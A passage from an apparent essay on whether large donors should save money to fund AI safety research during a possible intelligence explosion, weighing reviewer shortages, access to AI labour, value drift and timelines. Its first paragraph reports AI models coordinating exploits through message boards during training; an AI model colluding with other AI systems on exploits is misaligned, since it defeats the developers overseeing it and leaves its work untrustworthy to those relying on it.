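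AI researchers' work may also be hard to trust. Mowshowitz describes how OpenAI kept training its models for months while the models coordinated exploits through message boards. A foundation that hired a million AI researchers would need people able to check their work. If checking one result takes a person a day, today's 600 technical researchers could check about 130,000 results a year by doing nothing else. AI systems could do some of the checking, but then someone would have to check those systems. There might therefore still be a shortage of trained people, but of reviewers instead of researchers. Training reviewers takes years, so it is the kind of spending that MacAskill himself wants donors to do early.

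Donors may also be unable to buy AI research labour. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some internal work with GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. Developers might keep their best systems to themselves for safety reasons, or because using them is worth more than a charity could pay. AI systems that do research also need chips, and during an intelligence explosion every developer would be bidding for the same chips.

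### Keeping the promise to give later

A donor who saves has to trust whoever will control the money in ten years. MacAskill and Davidson discuss the risk that a donor's values will drift, and the option of giving the money irrevocably to an independent foundation bound by a constitution. This protects against drift but can also prevent the foundation from using what it learns later, because nobody writing the constitution in 2026 knows what an intelligence explosion will require. A more ordinary danger is that most of the money never reaches a charity. Going by Asterisk's figures, if rich people give away 1.5% of their wealth a year while it grows at 5%, their fortunes keep growing.

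MacAskill lists other ways the plan could go wrong. New money may crowd out the saved money, a richer world may offer worse opportunities, and a foundation that spends too fast may attract grifters or distort the field. The risk of spending too fast can also be a reason not to save, since a foundation that gives away 5% of its money by 2029 would have to rush to spend the other 95% if the intelligence explosion followed soon after.

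He also thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, who can give all their money to good projects now. A foundation with billions runs out of good projects long before it runs out of money, so its last dollar this year may do very little.

Large donors who save need to decide in advance what would make them start spending. In an interview with Wiblin recorded on 2 July 2026, Toby Ord said that self-improving AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. If he is right, a foundation waiting for the explosion could reach 2040 with most of its money unspent and the alignment problem still unsolved.
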